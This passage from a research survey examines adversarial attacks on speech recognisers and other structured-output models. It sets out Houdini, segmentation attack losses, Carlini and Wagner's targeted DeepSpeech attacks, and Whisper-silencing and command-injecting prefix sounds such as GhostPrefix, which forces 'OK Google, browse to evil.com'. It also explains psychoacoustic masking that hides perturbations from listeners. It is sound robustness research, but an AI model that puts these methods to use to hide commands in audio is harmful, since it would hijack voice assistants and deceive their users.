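"Perceptibility" here is the square root of the average squared change per pixel. The paper bases its claim that the perturbation is up to 50% less perceptible on the values at the end of the runs, which were 0.0048 for Houdini and 0.0093 for the training loss. But those runs had not done equal damage. When half the joints were still correct, the values were 0.0037 and 0.0048, a reduction of 23%. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, all four values are between about 1 and 2.4 brightness levels out of 255, so most viewers would probably have missed either perturbation.

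The speech experiment used all 2,620 recordings in the clean test set of LibriSpeech, a collection of speech from audiobooks. The rival output was "Forty Two" for every recording. The recogniser's word error rate was 12% without an attack.

| Perturbation bound ε | WER with the CTC loss | WER with Houdini |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20% | 46.5% |
| 0.1 | 29.8% | 66.5% |
| 0.2 | 51% | 85.4% |
| 0.3 | 68% | 96.1% |

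Houdini at a bound of 0.1 raised the WER about as much as the CTC loss at 0.3. The character error rate, which counts wrong letters instead of wrong words, rose much less, to 12% with Houdini and 9.3% with CTC at the largest bound. These figures are hard to reconcile with the WER. An English word and the space after it average five or six characters, so 12% is less than one wrong character per word, too few to spoil 96% of the words if each error spoils only one. Perhaps many of the errors were missing or extra spaces, each of which spoils two words, or perhaps the two rates are not on the same scale. The recogniser also had no separate language model, which might have repaired some of the misspellings.

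Semantic segmentation labels every pixel of an image with a class such as road or pedestrian. Researchers score it by mean intersection over union (mIoU), which measures the overlap between the predicted and true regions, averaged over the classes. An untargeted attack on street scenes needed a perceptibility of 0.0026 to halve the mIoU when it used Houdini, and 0.0037 when it used the training loss.

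One NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Cisse and colleagues found the advantage clear for speech but saw no large difference in the scores for the image tasks. Another asked whether the two losses performed about equally on those tasks.

### Where the gain came from

The results are usually read as evidence that it pays to optimise the task error itself, but Houdini's gradient supports a narrower reading. A whole sentence has only one score gap. The task error and the bell-curve factor therefore multiply the entire gradient by a single positive number. For a limit on the largest change to any sample, the kind used in the speech experiment, Cisse and colleagues give the step of the fast gradient sign method. Only signs matter there, so the positive number drops out and the step becomes

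ε · sign(∇ₓg(x, ŷ) − ∇ₓg(x, y))

The WER of "Forty Two" does not affect this step. The only new part, compared with an attack on the CTC loss, is the first term, which raises the score of one particular wrong sentence. The second term lowers the score of the true sentence. Robey and colleagues arrived at the same kind of score difference for classifiers six years later.

The pose attack divides the gradient by its length, which also removes any factor common to all its components. PCKh still affects this attack through the choice of a rival position outside the tolerance. Houdini's advantage therefore seems to come mainly from targeting the decision between a right and a wrong output, and less from the numerical value of the task error.

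Targeted attacks provide a further test of this explanation. If the mismatch between surrogate loss and task error is the problem, a better loss should help untargeted attacks much more than targeted ones. A targeted attack lowers the surrogate loss for a chosen output, and when that loss is an upper bound on the task error, making it low enough guarantees a low error relative to that output. For example, once the target sentence has more than half of the total probability, no other sentence can be more probable. Similarly, a heatmap close enough to the target heatmap must have its peak in the same place.

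The pose results fit this prediction. When Cisse and colleagues made the network output the pose from another picture, the perceptibility at 50% success was 0.0049 with Houdini and 0.0050 with the training loss. By the end of the runs, it was 0.0079 with Houdini and 0.0089 with the training loss. But the early speech attacks were weakest when the attacker wanted an exact sentence, and even Houdini mostly failed at that. The mismatch can therefore explain wasted effort in untargeted attacks, but not why targeted attacks are difficult.

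### Later losses for outputs with many parts

Most of the later evidence comes from segmentation, where the attacker has to change the labels of 100,000 pixels or more. *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023) traces the weakness of the cross-entropy to pixels that the model already mislabels. The derivative with respect to the correct label's score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that label. A correctly labeled pixel with p = 0.95 contributes 0.05, while a mislabeled pixel with p = 0.01 contributes 0.99. The mislabeled pixels therefore dominate the sum and can prevent the attack from changing the others.

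One of their remedies is a masked cross-entropy, which leaves out every pixel that is already wrong. A second version targets mIoU, which an attacker can't optimise directly for a single image because it depends on all test images together. For each class, the intersection over union is the number of correctly labelled pixels divided by the number of pixels that either belong to the class or wrongly received its label. Dropping the wrongly labelled pixels from the denominator gives the accuracy for that class, which is never smaller. The average accuracy over the classes is thus an upper bound on mIoU, and an attacker who pushes it down forces mIoU down too. To do this, the attack divides each pixel's loss by the number of pixels in its class, counted on the training data.

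Comparing the two masked losses is a cleaner test of matching the loss to the error measure than Houdini was, because they differ only in the class weights. Each loss did more damage on the measure it was designed for. On a model hardened against attacks, with a bound of 12 levels and 300 iterations, the weighted loss reduced mIoU to 6.7%, while the unweighted loss reduced it to 10.3%. The unweighted loss reduced pixel accuracy further, to 31.5%, compared with 36.9% for the weighted loss.

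*TsallisPGD* (Matyasko, Lou and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the cross-entropy gradient of each pixel by p^(1−q), where p is the probability the model gives the correct label and the attacker sets q. At q = −2, the attack concentrates on pixels with p near 0.75, which the model still labels correctly. Setting q to 1 gives the ordinary cross-entropy attack. The attack raises q from −2 to 1 as it runs. In a comparison of six losses across 21 settings, with 300 iterations each, the TsallisPGD loss had the best average rank, and cross-entropy came last or nearly last throughout. The table gives the percentage of pixels that the model still labelled correctly.

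| Images, model and bound | No attack | Cross-entropy | Masked cross-entropy | TsallisPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, undefended, ¼ level | 95.3 | 22.1 | 6.5 | 7.2 |
| Cityscapes, undefended, 1 level | 95.3 | 3.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Pascal VOC, hardened, 4 levels | 92.7 | 89.0 | 89.2 | 88.7 |
| Pascal VOC, hardened, 12 levels | 92.7 | 53.1 | 31.5 | 30.7 |

The choice of loss matters a great deal in the first and last rows. In the second row, even the poorly suited loss does nearly all the damage with a change of one brightness level, and in the third, no loss does much damage. Matyasko and colleagues write that early attacks with the averaged cross-entropy led to the mistaken belief that segmentation models are inherently more robust than classifiers. Stronger attacks later showed that segmentation models are about as vulnerable as classifiers.

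*Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (2026) uses a similar loss to attack networks that can give several labels to each node of a graph. It replaces the count of correct labels with an average of S-shaped curves, each close to 1 for a firmly correct label and close to 0 for a firmly wrong one. The gradient is largest for undecided labels and, as with Houdini, nearly vanishes for labels that the model gets firmly right, so the attack concentrates on those it can change more easily.

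### Attacks without a matched loss

Attacks on speech recognition have not needed a loss that closely matches the error measure. *Audio Adversarial Examples for Robust Hybrid CTC/Attention Speech Recognition* (2020) applied the fast gradient sign method to a recogniser's CTC part. For the part that generates the transcript step by step, it computed the perturbation from a window that slides along the output. The attacks produced a word error rate of up to 90%. Researchers still use the plain training loss. The untargeted attack on transcripts in *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (2026) maximises the CTC loss within a limit on loudness.

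The choice of loss also matters for tasks with simple outputs, such as image classification. Carlini and Wagner report that it changes the size of the final perturbation by a factor of three or more for images, and by less for speech. Their speech attack starts with the CTC loss and uses a more specialised loss only to make a successful perturbation quieter. If a poor choice of loss were the main reason for the gap between the tasks, we would expect a better loss to improve speech attacks more than image attacks.

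An attacker can also work without a gradient. *A Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Human Pose Estimation* (Mroczek and Kepski, 2026) describes an attack that queries the model and uses a pose similarity score directly. Each joint gets a value that falls from 1 towards 0 as the joint moves away from its original position, and the score is the average of these values. The attack starts from strong random noise. In each of 15 rounds, it tries 30 random changes, keeps the one that lowers the similarity most, and moves the image slightly back towards the original. This takes up to 902 queries per video frame.

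On sports videos, the attack lowered the average accuracy scores of four pose estimators by 0.08 to 0.15. The most affected estimator fell from 0.69 to 0.54, while random noise within the same limit lowered its score to 0.66. Some of that drop came from the separate detector that finds people in the frame, which missed 21.6 detections per video instead of 8.6. The altered frames had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of about 30 decibels, equivalent to changing every pixel by 8 levels.

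## Making a speech recogniser output an exact sentence

The Houdini loss was much more useful for causing any wrong transcript than for producing a particular one. Cisse and colleagues tried to make their recogniser output a chosen sentence by altering a recording over many iterations, each starting from the previous result. They came close only when the target sounded like the original. For a recording of "a great saint saint Francis Xavier", the target was "a green thank saint frenzier" and the output was "a green thanked saint fredstus savia", a WER of 60% against the target. For "no thanks I am glad to give you such easy happiness", the target was "notty am right to leave you soggy happiness" and the output was "no to ex i am right like aluse o yve have misser", a WER of 125%. When the target sounded quite different from the original, the transcript was wrong but not necessarily similar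 to the target.

When Cisse and colleagues say that speech is harder than vision, they are comparing speech with pose estimation and semantic segmentation, not with image classification. Poses and segmentation maps also have many parts, yet the same attack could make a network output a pose or map that the attacker chose. The number of parts is therefore not enough to explain why the attack could not produce exact sentences.

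### How much the attacker has to specify

Picking one label out of 1,000 takes log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits. Picking an arbitrary string of 40 characters, each a letter or a space, takes 40 × log₂ 27 ≈ 190 bits. An English sentence of that length takes far fewer because English is predictable. In 1951, Claude Shannon used guessing experiments to estimate its entropy at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character for a reader who knows the preceding text. At one bit per character, a 40-character sentence carries about 40 bits, equivalent to a choice among 10¹² equally likely sentences. In *Watch What You Pretrain For*, Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) count every sequence of five words from a vocabulary of 170,000, grammatical or not, which gives about 10²⁶ sequences, or 87 bits.

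A speech attacker also has fewer input values to change for each bit of output. Saying 40 characters takes about three seconds, which gives 48,000 audio samples, or 1,200 for each of the 40 bits. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 15,000 values for each bit of its label.

This arithmetic is weak evidence that speech is hard to attack. Targeted attacks on pose estimators worked, even though specifying one of 4,096 heatmap cells for each of 16 joints takes 192 bits, or somewhat less if near misses count.

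### How a CTC recogniser arrives at a sentence

DeepSpeech's training data doesn't show which frame belongs to which letter, so CTC accounts for every possible alignment. An alignment assigns one symbol to each frame, either a character or the blank. To turn it into text, the recogniser merges identical neighbours and then deletes the blanks. If "–" stands for the blank, the alignment "a a b – – b" becomes "abb". Without the blanks, the two b's would merge into one.

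Suppose a recording has only two frames, and in each of them the recogniser gives "a" a probability of 0.4 and the blank 0.6.

| Alignment | Probability | Text |
|---|---|---|
| a a | 0.16 | a |
| a – | 0.24 | a |
| – a | 0.24 | a |
| – – | 0.36 | (nothing) |

Three alignments give "a", so its probability is 0.64 and its CTC loss is −ln 0.64 = 0.45. An efficient algorithm computes this sum for any given sentence, even though three seconds of speech have 28¹⁵⁰ possible alignments. Finding the most probable sentence is harder, and recognisers approximate it in one of two ways. Greedy decoding takes the most probable symbol in every frame. In the example, it picks two blanks and outputs nothing, although "a" is the more probable text. Beam search follows several promising alignments at once and compares the resulting texts, so it can find "a". An attacker who wants an exact sentence therefore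 has to make the recogniser's particular decoder output it.

### Carlini and Wagner's attack

Carlini and Wagner looked for the quietest perturbation that would make DeepSpeech output a chosen sentence without a single wrong character. Their surrogate for an exact match was the CTC loss for the target:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · CTC(x + δ, t) subject to dBₓ(δ) ≤ τ

Here x is the recording, δ is the perturbation and t is the target sentence. The constant c sets how much matching the target matters relative to keeping the perturbation quiet, and dBₓ(δ) is the perturbation's peak level relative to the recording's, in decibels.

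A CTC loss of zero guarantees success, because the target then has all the probability and every decoder will output it. But an attack can succeed with a higher loss, since the target only has to be more probable than any other transcript. In the one example for which Carlini and Wagner plotted the loss, the recogniser output the target once the loss fell below 10. If they used natural logarithms, a loss of 10 means that the target had a probability of about 1 in 22,000, with the rest presumably spread over a huge number of variants. Lowering the loss further makes the perturbation larger than necessary.

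The attack started with a high limit τ and lowered it each time it found a solution, until it could find no more. It adjusted the whole recording at once, using gradients that ran back through the network and the preprocessing to every audio sample. Earlier work on hidden voice commands had built its audio one frame at a time.

For each of 100 recordings from Common Voice, a public speech collection, Carlini and Wagner picked ten wrong sentences at random as targets. The attack succeeded every time, and 95% of the perturbations were between 15 and 45 decibels quieter than the speech. Making one example took about an hour on a single graphics card, or a few minutes each when they made ten at once.

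The CTC loss also wastes effort on letters that are already right. If the target is "ABCD" and DeepSpeech outputs "ABCX", only the last letter has to change, but the loss also falls when the "A" becomes more like an "A". Carlini and Wagner's alternative compares the score of the target symbol in each frame with that of its strongest rival:

ℓ = max(highest rival score − target score, 0)

Once the target symbol has the highest score in a frame, the loss for that frame is zero, and further changes to the audio can go towards the other frames. The attack also used a separate constant c for each character, because some characters were harder to produce and a constant large enough for those would have been too large for the rest.

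This loss requires knowing which symbol belongs in which frame, and there are too many alignments to try them all. The attack therefore first uses the CTC loss to find a successful example, then keeps that example's alignment fixed while making the perturbation quieter. The perturbation's average level fell from −31 to −38 decibels, which reduced its amplitude by more than half. These quieter examples worked reliably only against a greedy decoder. With beam search, the transcript was often closer to the target than to the original sentence, but did not match the target exactly.

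| What DeepSpeech had to output | Average level of the perturbation | Share of the recording's peak amplitude |
|---|---|---|
| A chosen sentence, with the CTC loss | −31 dB | 1/35 |
| A chosen sentence, with the alignment fixed (greedy decoding only) | −38 dB | 1/79 |
| A chosen sentence, starting from classical music | −20 dB | 1/10 |
| 50 characters per second | −18 dB | 1/8 |
| Nothing | below −45 dB | less than 1/178 |

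DeepSpeech can output at most one character per frame, or fifty characters per second, which is nearly four times the rate of the three-second sentence above.

The length of the target had little effect on the size of the perturbation. Each extra character multiplies the number of possible strings by 27, but it raised the perturbation by only about 0.1 decibels, or 1.2% in amplitude. At that rate, a target 40 characters longer needs a perturbation 1.6 times as large. The number of possible sentences was therefore not the main obstacle for an attacker with full access to this recogniser.

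Longer recordings were easier to attack. Carlini and Wagner's explanation is that an attack on a long recording can keep some sounds that already fit the target and suppress the rest, which is easy, while an attack on a short one has to create new sounds. They thought this effect roughly cancelled out the effect of longer targets, but could not confirm it statistically.

An adversarial example needed a perturbation about 10 decibels louder to survive random noise at −30 decibels, and about 15 decibels louder to survive MP3 compression.

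### Why a single step is not enough

The fast gradient sign method can garble a transcript, but Carlini and Wagner could not use it to produce a chosen sentence. To see why, they measured the CTC loss for the target sentence along two straight lines from the same recording, one in the direction given by the fast gradient sign method and the other towards an adversarial example they had already found. Along the first line, the loss fell faster near the recording but soon levelled off, still too high for the recogniser to output the target. Along the second, it fell more slowly at first but eventually became low enough to produce the target sentence.

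Carlini and Wagner attribute this to the non-linearity of the recogniser. The preprocessing takes the logarithm of the energy at each frequency, which is far from linear. DeepSpeech's recurrent layers pass information from each frame to the next, so a change at the start of a three-second recording can go through the same non-linear functions about 150 times. The gradient at the original recording therefore stops being a useful guide once the recording has changed a little.

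The plot covers only one recording, and the contrast with images is smaller than it seems. Kurakin and colleagues' single-step attack on photographs also levelled off as they raised the bound, but by then it had caused many errors, which is all an untargeted attack has to do. An attack aiming for a target sentence must produce the right symbols throughout the recording.

### Recognisers that generate text

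DeepSpeech is no longer typical. Whisper, a widely used family of recognisers that OpenAI released in 2022, works more like a machine translator. An encoder turns the recording into vectors, and a decoder uses them to generate the transcript one word piece at a time. At each step, the decoder uses attention to weight the vectors by their relevance.

Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, attacked nine Whisper models with a modified version of Carlini and Wagner's method. They doubled the weight of the first word piece in the loss because it was especially hard to change with the original method. Later pieces are probably easier because the decoder predicts each piece partly from the text before it. After "OK Google, browse", the word "to" is an obvious continuation, but the first word has no text before it.

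They tried to make each model transcribe 17 recordings as "OK Google, browse to evil.com". The models decoded with Whisper's standard beam search. The table gives the share of recordings for which the output matched this sentence exactly.

| Model size | Parameters | English-only model | Multilingual model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 39 million | 94% | 82% |
| Base | 74 million | 100% | 77% |
| Small | 244 million | 82% | 53% |
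| Medium | 769 million | 77% | 65% |
| Large | 1,550 million | – | 82% |

With so few recordings, one more or one fewer success changes a figure by six percentage points. Olivier and Raj say that they counted an attack only if the speech was at least 30 decibels above the perturbation, but the averages they give for the two largest multilingual models are 29.5 and 26.6 decibels, so those two results may rest on a looser standard. The attack succeeded on all 17 recordings against a smaller recogniser trained only on audiobooks. Whisper is harder to control than that model, but most attempts still worked. Making one example for the medium model took about 25 minutes on a much faster graphics card than Carlini and Wagner's.

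Whisper was less robust to untargeted attacks. A perturbation 35 decibels quieter than the speech raised the largest model's word error rate from 1.6% to 45%. White noise as loud as the speech, which has about 3,000 times the perturbation's energy, raised it only to 33%.

Before transcribing, the multilingual models also pick the recording's language from a fixed list, much as an image classifier picks a label. Olivier and Raj fooled this step in 30 iterations with perturbations 45 decibels below the speech, so the attack was as fast as attacks on images and its perturbations were as small. The medium model's WER on Armenian and Lithuanian then rose above 100%, since it transcribed them as a nonsensical mixture of languages. The attack did less damage on languages that were common in the model's training data, such as Italian.

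### Silencing or replacing a transcript

Whisper's decoder stops when it generates a special marker for the end of the text. An attacker can therefore get an empty transcript by changing only the decoder's first choice to that marker. In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained a 0.64-second sound for each of eight Whisper models to cause this when placed before speech. Each sound worked on over 97% of recordings not used in its training, and on more than 90% in three other speech collections. Random sounds of the same kind had no effect.

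The attack failed mostly on long recordings. For one medium-sized model, the recordings it failed to silence had transcripts averaging 43 words, compared with 17 for those it silenced. It still shortened the longer transcripts to an average of 25 words, mostly by deleting words and rarely by changing them. In *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, Wong and Shen (2025) found that sounds with a quarter of the amplitude still silenced two small Whisper models, although they ran most experiments only once. Raina and colleagues had found that larger models resisted the attack better as the limits on it were tightened.

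*GhostPrefix* (Liu, Innuganti and Yan, 2026) extended the method from silence to exact sentences. It trained short sounds that made a recogniser output "OK Google, browse to evil.com" whatever the speaker said afterwards. A separate sound for each model produced exactly this transcript for 84% to 99.6% of recordings on six Whisper models, and for 91% to 92% on two Meta recognisers with a decoder built like a large language model.

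Liu and colleagues explain that the opening sound strongly influences the first word pieces, and that each piece then influences the next. Once the decoder has generated the target sentence and the end marker, it stops, so the real speech never reaches the transcript. In a CTC model, by contrast, a short sound mainly affects the output for nearby frames. Liu and colleagues made five CTC models insert "Give me a wrong answer" before an otherwise nearly correct transcript in 94% to 99.9% of cases, but they report replacing the whole transcript only for models that generate text one piece at a time.

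Unlike in 2017, the attacker doesn't need to know what the speaker will say or to compute a new perturbation for every recording. However, the sound is audible, which makes the attack easier to notice. The attacker also needs full access to the model to train a new sound for each target sentence.

### What the recogniser knows about language

A recogniser that accounts for which words tend to follow one another would be unlikely to output "fredstus savia", and it might also correct some of the damage from other attacks.

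*Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest recent evidence. Its untargeted attack uses a language model to predict what a speaker will say next, so that it can perturb live speech before hearing it. The attack raised the word error rate (WER) of Wav2Vec 2.0, a CTC recogniser, from 2% to as much as 36%. The same perturbations raised the WER of HuBERT, another CTC recogniser, to as much as 19%. On a small Whisper model, four variants of the attack all left the WER within about 1.5 percentage points of its normal 4%.

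Xie and colleagues suggest that Whisper's decoder uses the surrounding words to override corrupted sounds. They also mention its much larger set of transcribed training data and its different preprocessing as possible explanations, and their experiment can't separate the effects of the three.

Tests with ordinary disturbances are also hard to interpret. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026), noise as loud as the speech raised the word error rate of a recogniser built on the language model Qwen only from 4.7% to 7.4%, but masking 30% of the audio raised it to 33.9%, an increase of about 29 points. The same masking raised the error rate of Wav2Vec 2.0, without a language model, by 27 points, from 32.1% to 58.9%. The paper concludes that how much a recogniser compresses the audio matters as well as the language model's training.

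A decoder's knowledge of language helps it repair damage that wasn't designed for that decoder, as in Xie and colleagues' transfer test. But an attacker who can compute gradients through the decoder can use its tendency to continue a text, as Liu and colleagues did with their sounds.

### Weak transfer between recognisers

Adversarial images often transfer from one model to another, but speech attackers have had much less success with transfer, especially for exact sentences. Cisse and colleagues played a few untargeted examples to Google Voice, which transcribed "Her bearing was graceful and animated" as "Mary was grateful then admitted". But *The Faults in our ASRs* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020) reports that optimised attacks on speech are unlikely to transfer even between two recognisers with the same architecture, settings, training data and random seed.

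They blame graphics cards, whose calculations vary slightly, so that otherwise identical training runs can produce models with different decision boundaries. This can't be a complete explanation, because researchers train image classifiers on the same hardware and adversarial images still transfer. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) also disputes it, arguing that the adversarial examples were too closely fitted to DeepSpeech and that their fragility matters more than differences between models. It cites CommanderSong, an attack that hides commands in songs, whose creators trained it to withstand random noise and which did transfer from one recogniser to another. Abdullah and colleagues suspect that the second recogniser was a modified version of the first.

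Later work by Abdullah and others identified recurrent layers and vocabulary size as obstacles to transfer (summarised in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, 2022). Olivier and colleagues then found a group of recognisers for which exact targets transfer fairly well. These models, which include Wav2Vec 2.0 and HuBERT, first learn to predict hidden parts of recordings from large amounts of untranscribed speech, then learn to transcribe.

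Olivier and colleagues used three such models to make 85 adversarial examples, with the speech 30 decibels above the perturbation, and tested them on twelve other models. On six models trained on similar recordings, the output matched 50% to 81% of the target at the word level. The match was about 20% on two models trained on other recordings, and 6% to 7.5% on four without this kind of training. Even the best result fell short of the exact match that Carlini and Wagner required.

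They suggest that models trained to predict the recording itself have to learn many of the same features, while models trained only to transcribe can each rely on different ones. An attack with an exact target depends on many features, so it transfers only between models that share most of them. They did not measure this overlap directly, but they tested whether attacks with more exact targets transfer less well.

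The image test used a classifier with ten labels and required the attack to control the order of the top few labels, not just the top one. The success rate on the attacked model stayed above 95%. On other models, it was over 30% when only the top label counted, and fell towards 10%, the level of chance, as the attack had to order more labels. The speech test had an easier target, requiring only that the transcript begin with an added "But". These attacks transferred between five small recognisers 18% of the time on average, whereas Abdullah and colleagues had found no transfer for whole sentences. A good part of the weakness in transfer therefore comes from how much of the output the attacker wants to control, and it appears in images too when the target is equally demanding.

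Attacks on Whisper transfer poorly between models, even when the attacker only wants the model to output nothing. In Wong and Shen's test, a sound trained on one small Whisper model silenced it for 95% of recordings but never silenced an even smaller model. A sound trained on the smaller model never silenced the larger one either. Raina and colleagues could train one sound to work on several models at once, but they thought it was unlikely to work on a model left out of the training.

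Liu and colleagues leave transfer to commercial recognisers for future work, but in one of their demonstrations the attack did not transfer to Zoom's recogniser. They played their sound to a voice assistant based on Whisper while Zoom transcribed the same conversation. The assistant's transcript began with "Give me a wrong answer", but Zoom's contained only the user's question. They take this as a sign that the sound is inconspicuous.

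## Why changes to speech can be heard

When Carlini and Wagner made DeepSpeech output sentences of their choice, the perturbations peaked on average 31 decibels below the speech. Every 20 decibels is a factor of ten in amplitude, so −31 dB is a ratio of 10^(−31/20) = 0.028. That is slightly smaller than the 0.031 ratio of a common norm bound for images, 8 of 255 brightness levels. But when Qin and colleagues played recordings altered by the same method, listeners reported noise in 66% of them. Part of the contrast arises because image perturbations are judged more leniently, since viewers notice many changes of 8 levels too. The rest arises because the two ratios compare different things.

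### What a decibel figure leaves out

Carlini and Wagner compare the largest sample of the perturbation with the largest sample of the recording:

dBₓ(δ) = 20·log₁₀(max |δᵢ|) − 20·log₁₀(max |xᵢ|)

Speech reaches its peak loudness only briefly. Suppose a recording peaks at 10,000 on the 16-bit scale, which runs up to 32,767. At −31 dB, the perturbation can change any sample by up to 282. During a stressed vowel, that is a few per cent of the signal. In the pause before the next word, room noise may keep the samples within 30 of zero, so the perturbation can be about nine times as large as the noise. Carlini and Wagner liken 31 dB to the difference between a person talking and the background noise of a quiet room. People can often hear that background once the talking stops. In pictures, dark areas, where the signal is weak, hide larger changes than mid-grey areas do.

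Perturbations can also be heard at frequencies where the speech has little energy. A vowel has most of its energy in a few low bands, but a norm bound lets the perturbation use every frequency up to 8,000 Hz, the highest that 16,000 samples per second can represent. Because the limit is the same for every sample, the attack adds noise in the pauses and the empty frequencies too. This noise usually sounds like a faint, steady hiss.

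Many papers use the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) instead, which compares average energies:

SNR = 10·log₁₀(average energy of the recording / average energy of the perturbation)

A higher SNR means a quieter perturbation. The two measures can differ widely for the same sound. If the recording in the example has a root-mean-square amplitude of 1,000 and the perturbation changes every sample by the full 282, the SNR is 20·log₁₀(1,000/282) = 11 dB, although the peaks are 31 dB apart.

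*TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi et al., 2026) requires an SNR of at least 27 dB, enforced by capping the change in each sample at 1/22 of the recording's root-mean-square amplitude. The paper describes perturbations within this limit as nearly imperceptible. In the example, the limit allows changes of up to 45, which is still more than the room noise in the pause.

In *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples*, Vadillo and Santana (2020) tested whether a perturbation that meets the usual decibel limit is hard to hear. They attacked a classifier of one-word commands, such as "yes" and "stop", with perturbations that each had to work on every recording of a given command. Earlier papers had treated peak levels below −32 dB as acceptable, and about 90% or more of the recordings of each command met that limit. They then measured speech and background separately, defining speech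 as the stretch that held 95% of the energy. By average amplitude, the perturbation stayed well below −32 dB during speech but exceeded −20 dB in the background of about half the recordings.

They also gave 18 people an ABX test. A listener hears the original and altered recordings as A and B, in either order, then hears one of them again as X and says which it was. Guessing gives 50%. Listeners were right 97.2% of the time for quiet recordings, 91.7% for medium ones and 55.6% for loud ones. Each figure is based on 36 answers. The perturbation had the same strength for every recording, so it was relatively louder on the quiet ones, some of which may have failed to meet the −32 dB limit. Still, most recordings met the limit, and this did little to keep listeners from hearing the change.

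The same study contains a hint that hearing is only part of the explanation. Vadillo and Santana first made a separate perturbation for each recording and found these "undoubtedly imperceptible", though this was their own impression and they ran no listening test on them. Their classifier had only 12 labels and the attack could aim for any wrong one, which is close to the standard image attack. If an audio attack with such an easy goal can be that quiet, then part of the hiss in the attacks on DeepSpeech comes from requiring a whole sentence.

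### The masking threshold

An attacker can make the noise harder to hear by spreading it unevenly, because a loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible. MP3 compression uses this effect, called frequency masking, to select which parts of a recording to discard. The masking threshold is the level below which the recording makes any added sound inaudible at a given frequency and moment. Qin and colleagues compute it in four steps.

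1. They cut the recording into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples, about an eighth of a second each, and use a Fourier transform to find the energy at each frequency. A file doesn't determine how loudly someone will play it, so they shift the decibel scale to put the strongest component at 96 dB.
2. They pick out the maskers, the components loud enough to hide others. A masker has to be a local peak, lie above the threshold in quiet and be the strongest component within half a Bark. The threshold in quiet is the faintest level a person can hear with no other sound present, about 23 dB at 100 Hz but −5 dB near 3,300 Hz. The Bark scale divides the main range of hearing into 24 bands that match the ear's own resolution.
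3. They work out what each masker hides. For a masker of P decibels at position b on the Bark scale, the threshold at its own frequency is P − 6.025 − 0.275b. Towards lower frequencies, the threshold falls by 27 dB per Bark. Towards higher ones, it falls by 27 − 0.37(P − 40) dB per Bark if P is above 40, so louder sounds hide more of what lies above them.
4. They convert the thresholds of all maskers and the threshold in quiet from decibels to energies, add them up at each frequency, and convert the sum back.

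For a single tone of 70 dB at 1,000 Hz, which is 8.5 on the Bark scale, the formulas give these thresholds:

| Frequency | Threshold without the tone | Threshold with the tone |
|---|---|---|
| 850 Hz (one Bark lower) | 4 dB | 35 dB |
| 1,000 Hz | 3 dB | 62 dB |
| 1,165 Hz (one Bark higher) | 3 dB | 46 dB |
| 1,355 Hz (two Barks higher) | 2 dB | 30 dB |

A perturbation of 40 dB at 1,165 Hz is therefore inaudible while the tone lasts but easy to hear as soon as the tone stops. Noise-like sounds mask more than pure tones do, but Qin and colleagues treat every masker as a tone to avoid overestimating the masking.

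### Moving the perturbation under the speech

To use the threshold in an attack, Qin and colleagues add a second term to the loss:

ℓ(x, δ, t) = ℓ_net(x + δ, t) + α · ℓ_θ(x, δ)

ℓ_θ(x, δ) = average over all frequencies k of max(p_δ(k) − θₓ(k), 0)

The first term is the recogniser's cross-entropy for the target sentence t. In the second, p_δ(k) is the level of the perturbation at frequency k and θₓ(k) is the masking threshold of the original recording. This second term is a hinge loss, which is zero wherever the perturbation lies below the threshold and grows as the perturbation rises above it. A weak perturbation in a pause can therefore add to the loss even when a strong one under a loud vowel does not.

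Minimising both terms from the start worked badly, because it is hard to push a large perturbation below the threshold while also fooling the recogniser. Qin and colleagues therefore split the search into two stages. The first ignores masking and looks for a small perturbation under an ordinary norm bound, which starts at 2,000 on the 16-bit scale and shrinks by a fifth or more each time the attack passes a check. After 1,000 iterations, the second stage drops the norm bound and minimises the full loss for 4,000 iterations. Every 20 iterations, it raises the weight α by 20% if the recogniser still outputs the target, and every 50 iterations it lowers α by 20% if the recogniser doesn't.

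They attacked Lingvo, a Google recogniser that generates text with an attention decoder, as Whisper does. Lingvo transcribed all 1,000 altered recordings exactly as the attackers intended, with target sentences about as long as the originals. It got the whole sentence right for only 58.6% of the unaltered recordings.

Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues had tried masking a year earlier, in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018). They attacked Kaldi, an open-source recogniser that combines a neural network with an older statistical model of speech. They took the thresholds from MP3 compression and scaled down the gradient wherever the perturbation came close to them. A setting λ let the perturbation exceed the thresholds by a chosen number of decibels.

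Strict masking made the attack much harder. After 500 iterations, the word error rate measured against the target sentence was 2% without thresholds, 36% with λ at 20 dB, and 138% with λ at zero, where most transcripts bore little relation to the target. Longer searches helped, and with up to 5,000 iterations, at most 9 of 100 attempts failed at any setting tested. Fitting the target's sounds to the most suitable moments in the recording, instead of spacing them evenly, had reduced the error rate at 20 dB from 64% to 36% and made the perturbation less audible, as measured against the thresholds.

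The average SNR is misleading in these experiments too. Perturbations made with λ set to zero exceeded the hearing thresholds by less than those made with λ set to 20 dB, but their average SNR was worse, at 19.4 dB compared with 21.8 dB.

### What listeners noticed

Qin and colleagues recruited 80 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and removed three who failed questions with obvious answers. They used 100 of their recordings, and also attacked these with Carlini and Wagner's method, using the same target sentences. Each participant wore headphones, answered one kind of question 20 times and could replay every sound.

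| Question and answer | Unaltered recording | Carlini and Wagner's method | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there any background noise? "Yes" | 19% | 66% | 23% |
| Is this identical to the original? "Yes" | 85% | 24% | 76% |
| Which sounds more natural, this or the original? "The original" | – | 82% | 66% |

In a direct comparison of the two attacks, people preferred the masked version 83% of the time. The difference between 19% and 23% was not statistically significant.

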